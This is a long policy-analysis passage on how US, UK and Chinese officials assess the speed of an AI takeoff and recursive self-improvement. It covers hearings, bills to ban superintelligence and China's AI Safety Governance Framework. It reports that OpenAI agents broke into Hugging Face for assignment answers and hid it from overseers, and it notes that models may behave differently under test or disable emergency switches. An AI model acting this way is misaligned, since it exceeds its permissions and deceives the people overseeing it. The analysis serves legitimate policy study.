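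One obstacle Russell described was that language models could not deliberate for long before answering, because they pass each input through a fixed number of layers. About 14 months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and models of this kind largely get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. This makes the gaps Russell listed a weaker reason to expect slow progress, and it supports his advice not to bet against human ingenuity.

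### What the senators made of the testimony

The official transcript of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows how a hearing can obscure a disagreement. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, told the witnesses of superhuman AI, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away." He suggested it was perhaps just a couple of years away.

The witnesses had not agreed on the timing. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for the misuse of biology, and in his reply he put truly autonomous models somewhat later. Russell had given no date. In his written testimony, Bengio gave a "significant probability" to superhuman AI within a few years but also allowed for a couple of decades, and he repeated this range to Blumenthal. The chair then called on Russell, who talked about safety research.

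Blumenthal had also said in his opening statement that AI development had "accelerated at a stunning pace" because of better chips and algorithms. Amodei's figures, which Blumenthal seems to have had in mind, show growth at a constant percentage rate. Such growth adds more each year in absolute terms, so it is easy to describe as acceleration, but it doesn't require a feedback loop. A senator who mistook it for growth driven by a feedback loop might think a takeoff had already begun.

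AI's role in building AI came up during a discussion of working conditions. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, asked about poorly paid workers in Kenya who had screened disturbing text for OpenAI. Amodei replied that Anthropic used one copy of its AI system to help train another, which reduced the need for such work. This was a small example of AI R&D automation, but Hawley's follow-up was about jobs for Americans. He had little reason to pursue automated R&D in 2023, when, as Amodei told the subcommittee, AI agents were "not particularly effective".

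The senators mostly treated speed as a reason to act quickly. Amodei encouraged this when he compared the two to three years before "very scary applications" with the five to seven years he thought it would take to move chip production to the United States. Bengio made a similar argument about regulation, saying that governments would probably not be ready if human-level AI arrived within five years. Both arguments hold even if progress is steady, so the subcommittee could accept them without considering a takeoff.

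The panel was also poorly suited to testing whether progress might stall. Amodei noted in his testimony that all three witnesses had signed the same public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Russell had doubts about scaling, but no witness argued that the danger was remote.

### The Senate roadmap of 2024

In autumn 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues from both parties held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 participants. One, on 6 December, was about risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios".

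In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the AI Insight Forum that humanity was on a path of "accelerating advances" in AI, and pointed out that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) drew partly on his July testimony. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* may be the most pessimistic contribution. In it, Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. The public can read these statements but not the discussion, so it is hard to tell whether anyone changed their mind.

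The four senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap in May 2024. They wrote that it identified areas of consensus and disagreement, and questions that needed more work, one of which was AGI. The senators noted that experts disagreed about what AGI was, and encouraged the relevant committees to define it better, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. They did not explicitly ask the committees to assess the speed of progress after AGI.

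This was an honest response to conflicting advice, but it sent the question back to the committees, which had more legislative power and usually less time for it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter rules on advanced AI, objected that relying on committees could delay legislation until it was too late to be effective. Miller and Hendrix found in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (2024) that other reactions were also mostly negative, although IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap. The strength of the institute's objection depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If progress is slow, another year of committee work would do little harm and may well produce a better law.

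### The US-China commission and the race to AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its 2024 annual report, released that November, was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project national priority.

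The case for the programme rests mainly on first-mover advantage. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission argues that a country with a lead in key technologies will "tip the balance of power in its favor", especially where the first mover has an advantage. This argument applies to AGI only if AGI is achievable soon, China might otherwise develop it first, and a lead would last long enough to matter.

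These assumptions needed more support than the commission gave them. Its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) counts six hearings and 59 witnesses, but their topics ranged from consumer products to the Chinese military's ability to keep foreign forces out of a conflict. The hearing most relevant to AGI, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lasted one day in February and also covered other technologies. Congress had also heard a more relaxed view of China from Russell, who told the Senate in July 2023 that Americans had "slightly overstated" the Chinese threat, since Chinese laboratories were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. The gap has since narrowed, so his assessment is a poor guide to China's position today, but it was in the congressional record when the commission wrote its report.

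The commission's definition of AGI also combines two levels of capability, so the commission did not have to estimate how long takeoff from one to the other would last. As quoted by MeriTalk, the definition covers systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in all cognitive domains, which would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could match an ordinary professional in every field and still be well behind the best mathematician or general. Getting from the first level to the second could take weeks or decades, and that time largely determines how valuable a lead would be.

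A related problem with the Manhattan Project comparison is that a programme to build AGI has no clear test of success, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos could judge theirs by whether the bomb exploded. Each improvement in AI would make it tempting to continue towards something more powerful.

Critics also worried about how China would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would respond if the United States openly pursued superintelligence, possibly by sabotaging the project. This objection is stronger if takeoff is fast, because a country that expected to fall permanently behind within months would have more reason to strike than one that expected to catch up.

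The commission's later working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), complicates its earlier argument. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about how China uses openly available models in its factories. The factories produce data that Chinese companies can use to improve their industrial AI, and this process depends less and less on the most advanced chips. *Two Loops* concludes that China could build an advantage even if American controls on training compute succeed. In this loop, using AI leads to better AI, but it requires machines, workers and production runs, so it is much slower than the kind of loop that could cause an intelligence explosion. The paper also suggests that reaching AGI first might not decide the competition.

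In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee on competition with China that he expected truly transformative AI around the end of 2026. By August 2026, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. Whether that counts as transformative is debatable, and the forecast would have been easier to check if a member had asked Clark what he expected AI to be able to do.

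### The Lords inquiry and its dated judgement

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which normally deals with media, digital and creative industries, went further than any of these bodies in judging a disputed question about the future. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), set out to examine how language models were likely to develop over the next three years. It noted that some people thought the technology was over-hyped, while others feared that machines would escape human control.

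The committee thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not "manifest" within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. It hoped that concern about existential risk would decline as people came to understand the technology better. In the meantime, it said, the government should keep monitoring the risk without letting it distract from AI's opportunities and more immediate dangers.

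The committee's wording is less reassuring than it sounds. On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means 80–90%, which would leave a 10–20% chance that existential risks manifest by early 2034. "Almost certain" would leave a chance of up to 5% by early 2027. If ministers believed those numbers, they would probably make existential risk a high priority. But the committee may have used the words in their everyday sense, in which case nobody can tell what probability it had in mind.

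It is also ambiguous what counts as an existential risk "manifesting". If it means a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation, the absence of one by 2027 will be very weak evidence about the risk, because someone who thought the chance was 4% and someone who thought it was one in a million would both expect nothing to happen. If it means that AI has become capable of causing such a catastrophe, whether this has happened is easier to misjudge and much harder to check.

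The committee did not base its judgement on an estimate of takeoff speed, although a ten-year forecast depends on one, at least implicitly. If AI reached human level in 2031, it might still be manageable in 2034 under a slow takeoff, but under a fast one it would have been far beyond human level for more than two years. Someone could therefore agree with the committee about when human-level AI will arrive and disagree completely about the risk by 2034.

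The committee was more cautious about catastrophes that would not threaten humanity's existence. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), it thought the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. But it did not rule out catastrophic risks, and it noted that experts had not agreed on any warning indicators. It wanted the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, to work on such indicators as an immediate priority. This recommendation has held up better than the ten-year forecast because indicators are useful whichever witnesses are right.

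Concern about regulatory capture gave the committee a reason to be wary of its own witnesses. In a UK Parliament transcript, the chair asks Phil Blunsom to describe the debate between those who saw limited risks in language models and those who saw existential ones. Blunsom was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models. He knew the technology well, but Cohere had a commercial interest in how strictly Parliament would regulate it. Independent experts would not have had this conflict of interest, but they would have known less about what companies were building.

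The inquiry was also slow compared with the technology. The UK Parliament's page *Large language models* shows that it opened in July 2023 and that the government responded in May 2024. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) records the debate on the report, which took place that November, more than 16 months after the inquiry opened. If time horizons double every seven months, AI could by then complete tasks about five times as long as at the start.

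### The Commons and later hearings

In its interim report of August 2023, the House of Commons science committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance and put the existential challenge last. The committee wrote that some people considered AI a major threat to human life, but did not say whether they were right. It added that governance should protect national security if such a threat was possible.

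In its final report, published in May 2024, the committee focused on whether existing regulators could cope. It advised the next government to be ready to legislate if they could not, and was concerned that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release. This lack of access is more relevant to takeoff than the report's brief treatment of existential risk, because a government that cannot test new models before release will struggle to notice when their development speeds up.

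By late November 2026, the prime minister had read MPs part of the letter from AISI's directors about recursive self-improvement. Unlike the witnesses of 2023, he was passing on the judgement of a state body that tests the models. But a prime minister can't explain how AISI weighed its evidence, and MPs would have learned more about that by questioning the directors.

### Why disagreements remained unresolved

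Legislators can get precise facts from reluctant witnesses. At the 2023 Senate hearing, Hawley asked Amodei how much of Anthropic belonged to Google. Amodei said he didn't remember exactly but suspected it was in the "low double digits". Hawley then quoted press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10%, and Amodei confirmed they were broadly correct.

Claims about the future received less scrutiny. At the same hearing, Bengio said that by his calculations, good regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". If reliable, this would be one of the most important numbers in the record, but the chair did not ask how he had calculated it.

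Amodei expected trends to continue, while Russell expected progress to depend on discoveries whose timing nobody could predict. Part of the difficulty is that the senators could not have settled this disagreement in 2023 by looking up facts or questioning the witnesses further. They could at least have asked each witness what he expected to see within two years if he was right and the other was wrong. Russell, for example, might have named a task that models would still fail at without a conceptual breakthrough, and the next committee could have checked whether they did.

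Questions about automated research are easier to investigate because companies already have data on how much of their research AI does, how much time staff spend checking its work, and how quickly their internal models are improving. Congressional committees can subpoena these records, whereas AISI depends on voluntary cooperation. A legislature could therefore help resolve the factual part of the dispute, though it has no special insight into whether returns to research will diminish.

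### From assessments to proposed bans

In 2026 some American legislators tried to act before the question of takeoff speed was settled. Senator Bernie Sanders and his House ally, Greg Casar, have between them supported three approaches, each aimed at a different part of a possible takeoff.

| Proposal | Target | Relation to takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Construction of new data centres | Limits growth in computing power |
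| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Forbids the level at which a takeoff would begin |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement, November 2026 | AI that builds better AI | Forbids the process that might drive a takeoff |

#### Limiting data centres

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate in March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium would slow progress considerably if computing power is the main bottleneck, but that is also the case in which a takeoff is least likely. A software intelligence explosion would, by definition, run on existing chips, which the bill would leave in use, so the moratorium would do less to prevent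 one.

#### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, before its full text was available. The announcement followed that summer's break-in at Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, looking for answers to an assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing after acknowledging to one another that it broke their instructions. The incident was evidence about control, but it did not show that AI was improving at an accelerating rate.

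Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

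Most writers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human level. The first definition is unusually broad because it starts at human level, roughly where a takeoff would begin. This helps a legislator who doesn't know how fast a takeoff would be, because a ban at human level would apply before the speed mattered. A ban that applied only to AI well above human level might come too late if companies could get from human level to that threshold in weeks.

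Such a broad definition may cover systems already in use. The magazine Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Current models outperform most people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of writing, and a court could reasonably call that a broad range of tasks. Sanders's office used a narrower phrase, systems that "surpass human intelligence", in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. A company whose system matched human performance without exceeding it could be breaking the law under the summary's definition but not under this one.

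The definition based on disempowerment avoids this problem but would be hard to apply. No safe test can show that a system could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer this from smaller abilities, and the inference would be less reliable if models behave differently when they detect a test. The sponsors also want to ban systems with certain dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Testers can check for these more easily, although a fairly weak system might have one of them.

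Besides the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency. Because the pause would last until the rules were set, companies would have a strong reason to help the agency finish quickly, and perhaps to press for weak rules.

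The most obvious political objection is that China would continue development. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and Gizmodo reports that Sanders wants penalties comparable to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Such agreements may be harder to verify than nuclear ones, because inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but a prohibited training run may look much like a permitted one from outside the building. Within two years, the US-China commission has urged Congress to win the race to AGI, and Sanders and Casar have urged it to stop the race. Both sides consider AGI achievable enough to justify extraordinary measures, but neither has published an estimate of how fast AI would improve once AGI is achieved.

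#### Banning recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Of the proposals, this one addresses takeoff most directly because it targets the feedback loop. Companies could keep improving and selling their models as long as AI did not take over the work of building the next models.

How much a ban would restrict companies depends on which sense of the term the law uses. In AISI's strict sense, a company could automate 99% of its research without violating the ban. By Amdahl's law, its research might then proceed up to 100 times as fast. In the looser sense, the ban would cover any company whose AI helps write training code, as every frontier developer's AI already does.

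Congress could choose a threshold in between, such as requiring people to do at least a tenth of the research, measured by how long the work would take without AI. In the simple formula, this would limit the speed-up to tenfold. But a company could assign its staff the easiest tenth, or have them approve results they had barely read. Regulators would need detailed access to its records to find out.

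A ban would also have to deal with safety research, since an AI system that finds and corrects a flaw in another model has, in a sense, built a better AI. Exempting such work would be sensible, but the same agents, code and computers can often also be used to make AI more capable. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better AI researcher.

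## Chinese official and state-affiliated assessments

Chinese officials' most direct published statement on runaway AI is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a state document on AI risk from China's main cybersecurity standards committee. The September 2025 version says that sudden "leaps" in AI's intelligence could not be ruled out, and that AI might then compete with people for control. This is closer to a description of fast takeoff than anything in the American threat assessments. But the framework is not binding, and the passage does not give a cause or a probability for such a leap.

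### Who speaks for the Chinese state

Statements by top leaders and the State Council, China's cabinet, carry the most weight, because ministries and local governments have to act on them. In August 2025 the State Council issued an opinion on "AI+", a campaign to promote the adoption of AI throughout the economy and society. Foreign ministry spokespeople also speak for the government, but usually in response to a particular dispute. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) cites an Associated Press report in which one spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, rejected AI warnings aimed at China and called for cooperation on global governance. His remarks show that Beijing disliked being cast as the danger, but give little indication of whether it expects AI to run out of control.

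TC260, the committee behind the AI Safety Governance Framework, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, credits the 2025 version to "the Chinese government", working with research institutes and companies. But the official announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls the framework a technical document of the committee. The national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework is therefore good evidence of what a powerful regulator was willing to publish, but weaker evidence of what the leadership believes.

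State-backed laboratories and institutes are further from government decision-making. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote a commentary on the 2025 version, and the Cyberspace Administration published the commentary on its website. The regulator presumably found his reading acceptable, so it carries more weight than an ordinary opinion piece, but publication does not make it policy.

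Individual academics have the least authority, even at institutions close to the Communist Party. Weng (翁, 2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, warns of an AI "Chernobyl" and argues that researchers wrongly treat AI as an ordinary social risk. Weng proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and fault-tolerant backup systems. Weng was a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, and had a state research grant. The article is one student's proposal, though it could easily be presented as the party's view. According to Geopolitechs, academic debate about AI governance remains intense in China but seems to have limited influence on policy.

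Company founders are outside this ranking. In November 2026, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai, called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that also created new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). His view is evidence of what Chinese developers are trying to do. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) likewise describes Chinese developers as seeking to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI.

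### The two versions of the governance framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Both versions mention AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. Version 2.0 adds the possibility of a sudden leap in AI capability and more ways to respond.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
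|---|---|---|
| Loss of control to AI | A future risk that AI will try to seize control from people | A future risk that AI will compete with people for control; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| Self-awareness | Listed as part of that risk | Still listed; the drafters cannot exclude it |
| Self-replication | Listed as part of that risk | Still listed |
| Sudden leap in ability | Not mentioned; the risk comes with "fast development" | Mentioned as something the drafters cannot exclude |
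| Main response | Emergency controls on AI in key sectors | People keep the final decision at critical stages; "circuit breakers" for extreme situations |

In version 1.0, the passage on uncontrollable AI is a single sentence at the very end of the list of risks. It falls under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The 2025 version adds a category for AI's wider effects on society, and the passage seems to belong there. (Geopolitechs describes version 1.0 as having this category too, but the 2024 text has only two, for risks inherent in the technology and risks from its use.)

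The leap is the most important addition for takeoff speed. In 2024 the committee promised to follow trends in AI closely and adjust its measures quickly as risks changed. That plan is reasonable if AI becomes dangerous gradually, since each year's systems give some warning about the next, but it works much less well if ability jumps between reviews. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state-run China Daily, the drafters wrote in the preface to version 2.0 that recent breakthroughs, including reasoning models, had been "beyond expectation". OpenAI had released the first reasoning model in the same month as version 1.0. The drafters may have added the leap because this progress surprised them and they wanted to allow for another surprise.

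They did not explain what could cause a leap. It might come from AI that automates AI research, a new training technique such as the one that produced reasoning models, or much larger computers. Version 1.0 does not discuss automated AI research. The cause matters for monitoring because a regulator worried about automated research would look at how companies use AI internally, while one worried about new techniques would follow the scientific literature.

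Both versions also list self-awareness alongside self-replication. AISI already tests models for self-replication skills, but no comparable test exists for self-awareness, and an AI system would not need self-awareness to escape control. A regulator that waited for signs of self-awareness could therefore miss a system that was already able to escape.

#### What the responses would do in a takeoff

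In version 1.0, the committee pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. For uncontrollable AI, it recommends only one, which is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety with efficient emergency controls. These could help if an AI system running a power grid malfunctioned, but they would not apply to a company's research computers, where a takeoff would presumably begin.

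In a more relevant measure, in the chapter on general governance, the committee recommends registering AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold. It also says these systems should be able to protect safety at every stage, including research and development. Such a rule could apply before a model's release because it depends on what the system can do. But the committee set no threshold, so the recommendation had no practical effect by itself.

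Version 2.0 goes further, adding an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that puts human control first, Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The drafters also suggest "one-click control" and circuit breakers for extreme situations. As Sheehan and Singer describe them, neither measure has a fixed limit that would trigger it, so somebody would have to decide that progress had become too fast or a system too powerful. The switch would also be least dependable in the case the drafters describe, where the AI is trying to take control and has a reason to disable it.

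Some other parts of the 2025 version repeat earlier advice. The 2024 text already recommended that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a commercial model, which Geopolitechs cites as an example of the 2025 version's more detailed advice. Doing so would be a sensible response to a faulty model, but if that model had already helped to train its successors, the company would also have to work out which of them to withdraw.

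### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

The Chinese term for loss of control, 失控 (*shīkòng*), has a broader meaning than "loss of control" usually has in English-language writing on AI safety. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It describes two dimensions. In the first, a person or machine fails to follow set rules or human wishes. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A delivery robot that drives into a pond is out of control in the first sense, even if people can still switch it off.

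The English texts of the framework vary in a similar way. In version 1.0, "loss of control" refers to faults in AI used for finance, energy or transport, caused by improper use or outside attacks. In version 2.0, it also refers to the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, possibly to terrorists. Only some uses concern AI that people cannot bring back under control, so counting how often the phrase appears would overestimate how much attention runaway AI receives.

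Translation also limits how closely anyone can compare the two versions in English. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the document includes an official English translation, but others circulate too. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage saying that the value of labour "is diminished", while Jiang's article gives the same phrase as "is weakened", so at least one of the two quotations does not use the official wording. Small differences in the passage on runaway AI, such as "seize control" in 2024 and "vying with humanity for control" in Jiang's version of the 2025 text, may therefore come from translators. Translation does not explain the sudden leap in the 2025 text, because the 2024 sentence contains nothing that a translator could have rendered that way.

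In the 2024 English text, the committee tells service providers to trace responsibility back to any "recursively employed AI models". The phrase concerns a chain of legal responsibility, in which one company's product relies on another company's model. A reader could mistake it for a reference to AI improving itself.

### From guidance to standards and tests

The framework matters more than its legal status suggests, because Chinese agencies tend to turn such guidance into binding standards. Sheehan and Singer write that TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0. By October 2025, standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks.

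The grading system in version 2.0 uses three factors: how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. These factors suit a product such as a medical chatbot. An AI system that ran most of a laboratory's research would rank high on intelligence but low on breadth of use if only a few hundred employees used it. Its grade would depend on how the standard combined the factors. If the top grade required wide use, this system would not qualify, even though it would be the kind most likely to set off a takeoff.

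According to Sheehan and Singer, the framework's drafters called for an AI safety assessment system, and a growing number of Chinese organisations were already evaluating models. But in October 2025, China's evaluation of frontier risks still lagged behind that of the United States.

It is also unclear which Chinese body corresponds to AISI. Geopolitechs describes the China AI Safety and Development Network (CnAISDA) as China's equivalent of the British, French and American institutes, but expects a new international organisation, WAIO, to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. An organisation that represents China and its allies at the UN may not have staff who can spend six weeks testing a model. If China lacks a counterpart that publishes test results, foreign governments will find it harder to tell whether Chinese AI is accelerating.

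Chinese experts also take part in international assessments. Some are government nominees to the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel, and Jian Wang and Haitao Song serve on the UN's scientific panel. Their participation doesn't commit the Chinese government to either report's view of how fast AI could advance.

### Five levels of self-improving AI

*The Last AI Built by Humans* is the fullest treatment of self-improvement from state-affiliated researchers. Thirty-five Chinese researchers published the technical paper on 10 September 2026 and revised it five days later. Their institutions include Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 爱范儿 (ifanr) in *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026). Because these include universities, a private company and a state-backed laboratory, the paper is hard to place in the ranking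 by authority and is best read as its authors' own view.

The paper ranks AI systems by how much of the improvement process they control.

| Level | What AI controls |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finding its own weaknesses and deciding how to fix them |
| 3 | Choosing what the model learns next |
| 4 | Deciding how the model adapts after deployment |
| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process itself |

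Suppose a company wants its model to get better at chemistry. At level 1, staff design a set of practice problems and AI writes them. At level 2, AI identifies chemistry as a weakness and picks a remedy. By level 5, it might find that practice problems are an inefficient way to teach and replace the whole method. Ifanr distinguishes such changes from self-correction, in which an AI system only checks its own answers. It says recursive self-improvement begins when the system improves the way research is done and passes the useful changes on to a successor.

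The paper sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About 370 (75.4%) were at levels 1 and 2, and 29 (5.9%) were at level 5. The Rundown AI points out that these figures classify research, and that sustained gains over several generations of models remain an open problem. The 29 papers therefore don't represent 29 AI systems running their own development. A small experiment could reach level 5 because AI redesigned its own method, even if it stopped improving after one round. The count also leaves out companies' unpublished work.

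The levels measure control, not speed, so they are a poor guide to takeoff speed. At level 1, people design every upgrade, but AI could still do most of the work and speed up research considerably. At level 5, progress could slow if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. OpenAI's safety framework includes a more direct measure of pace. One sign of its highest risk level for self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

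Level 5 also does not meet AISI's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. People can still set the objectives, protect the tests from interference, control which resources the system uses and veto a release. How much these powers would slow the process depends on how often people use them. Approving one finished model every six months would take little time, while approving each of thousands of experiments could make human judgement the bottleneck.

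The paper presents programming as the clearest route to self-improvement because a computer can test a software change at once. Feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. Even in programming, the tests must show that a change improved the system, not merely that the code runs. If the paper is right, a takeoff could be fast in software and much slower in fields that depend on physical experiments.

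The Rundown AI contrasts the Chinese authors, who present self-improvement as a milestone, with American companies that treat it as a risk. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, since American companies also pursue automated research. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes self-improvement as a possible way to contain the rising cost of developing advanced models. Chinese developers may have an additional reason to want it. TC260 complained in 2024 that some countries were using export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, and a company short of chips gains a lot from software that uses them more efficiently.

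#### A Chinese proposal to regulate the loop

Two months earlier, a column from the newspaper Economic Observer had proposed a different set of five levels, for regulation. In the version published on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) as *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), ordinary research assistants would need no extra rules. AI that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. AI that forms its own hypotheses or changes its own structure would face resource limits and compulsory outside tests. A system that did most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. At the fifth level, complete self-improvement, the column would in principle forbid unsupervised development and require international evaluation of every experiment.

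The column also suggests dividing the loop among different systems, so that the AI that proposes and makes a change cannot also judge whether it worked. This is more precise than banning AI that builds better AI, since a company could keep most of the benefits of automation. Somebody would still need to measure how much research AI does. Anthropic might fall into the licensed category if judged by how much code AI writes, but probably not if judged by how much research work AI completes with little supervision.

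The column's argument about timing fits well with the leap in the governance framework. Governments often increase their response to a danger as it grows, which works only if it grows slowly. The column argues that AI self-improvement could outpace this response, and that automation would also make people worse at noticing the danger. It describes the public examples so far as only partial or "weak" self-improvement. The column is not official policy, but it shows that a Chinese newspaper could publish a call for strict limits on self-improving AI.

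### Do officials take runaway AI seriously?

The changes to TC260's framework are the best evidence that the Chinese government takes extreme AI risks seriously. Between 2024 and 2025, the standards committee added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI capabilities, made preventing loss of control a principle and proposed emergency switches. Wang's commentary on the regulator's website described the aims as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

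Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, rather than being diplomacy designed to make China look responsible abroad. The regulator released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China promoted a plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. The first version had already led to domestic standards. This evidence is fairly persuasive for the framework as a whole, but the standards that had taken effect concerned labels on AI content, so they don't show that the passage on runaway AI would lead to anything similar.

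The evidence that officials give the danger a low priority is stronger. It is one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and political control of content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer judge that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice". CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from a research institute under the industry ministry, starts from the State Council's adoption campaign. Its preface describes a "flywheel" in which innovation and adoption drive each other, with safety as the core that keeps it turning. On this view, safety supports rapid adoption, and slowing down is not an obvious option.

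Chinese commentary on the UN panel's first report is consistent with this. Fudan University's research centre listed subjects that deserved more attention in future, including public computing power, energy, workers' incomes, export controls and liability for damage by AI agents. It did not list automated AI research. This is weak evidence of officials' views, because the centre is academic and was responding to a report that barely covered the subject.

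Concern about social stability can be compatible with concern about runaway AI. Sheehan and Singer observe that AI outside human control would also be outside the party's control. Because the party tries to manage what chatbots say about politics, it has an obvious reason to fear such a system. Officials could therefore take the danger seriously without sharing the worries about human extinction that motivate many Western researchers.

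Officials may also believe that runaway AI is possible but far off, in which case it would be consistent to promote adoption now and write emergency plans for later. Both versions of the passage use the word "future". If officials expected runaway AI within two or three years, their priorities would be much harder to explain. A binding rule on how companies use AI in their own research would be better evidence of urgency than another revision of the framework, because it would slow down companies that the government wants to succeed.

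## How official documents report expert disagreement

Official assessments often report that experts disagree about takeoff, but they rarely give the number on each side or explain why they differ. A minister who reads only that experts disagree cannot tell an even split from a single dissenter. The interviews that AISI funded in 2024 and CSET's July 2025 workshop give more detail, although both involved few people.

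### Where experts stand

Some experts expect automated AI research to compound, with each improvement making the next one easier. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) argues from published papers and released products that companies now have what they need to automate the engineering side of building today's AI. He adds that if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace people in coming up with new research directions too. Tom Davidson also takes rapid compounding very seriously, as does the scenario *AI 2027*. The best argument for this view is that human working time is now one of the main limits on AI research, and once AI can do that work, each better model will also be better at research.

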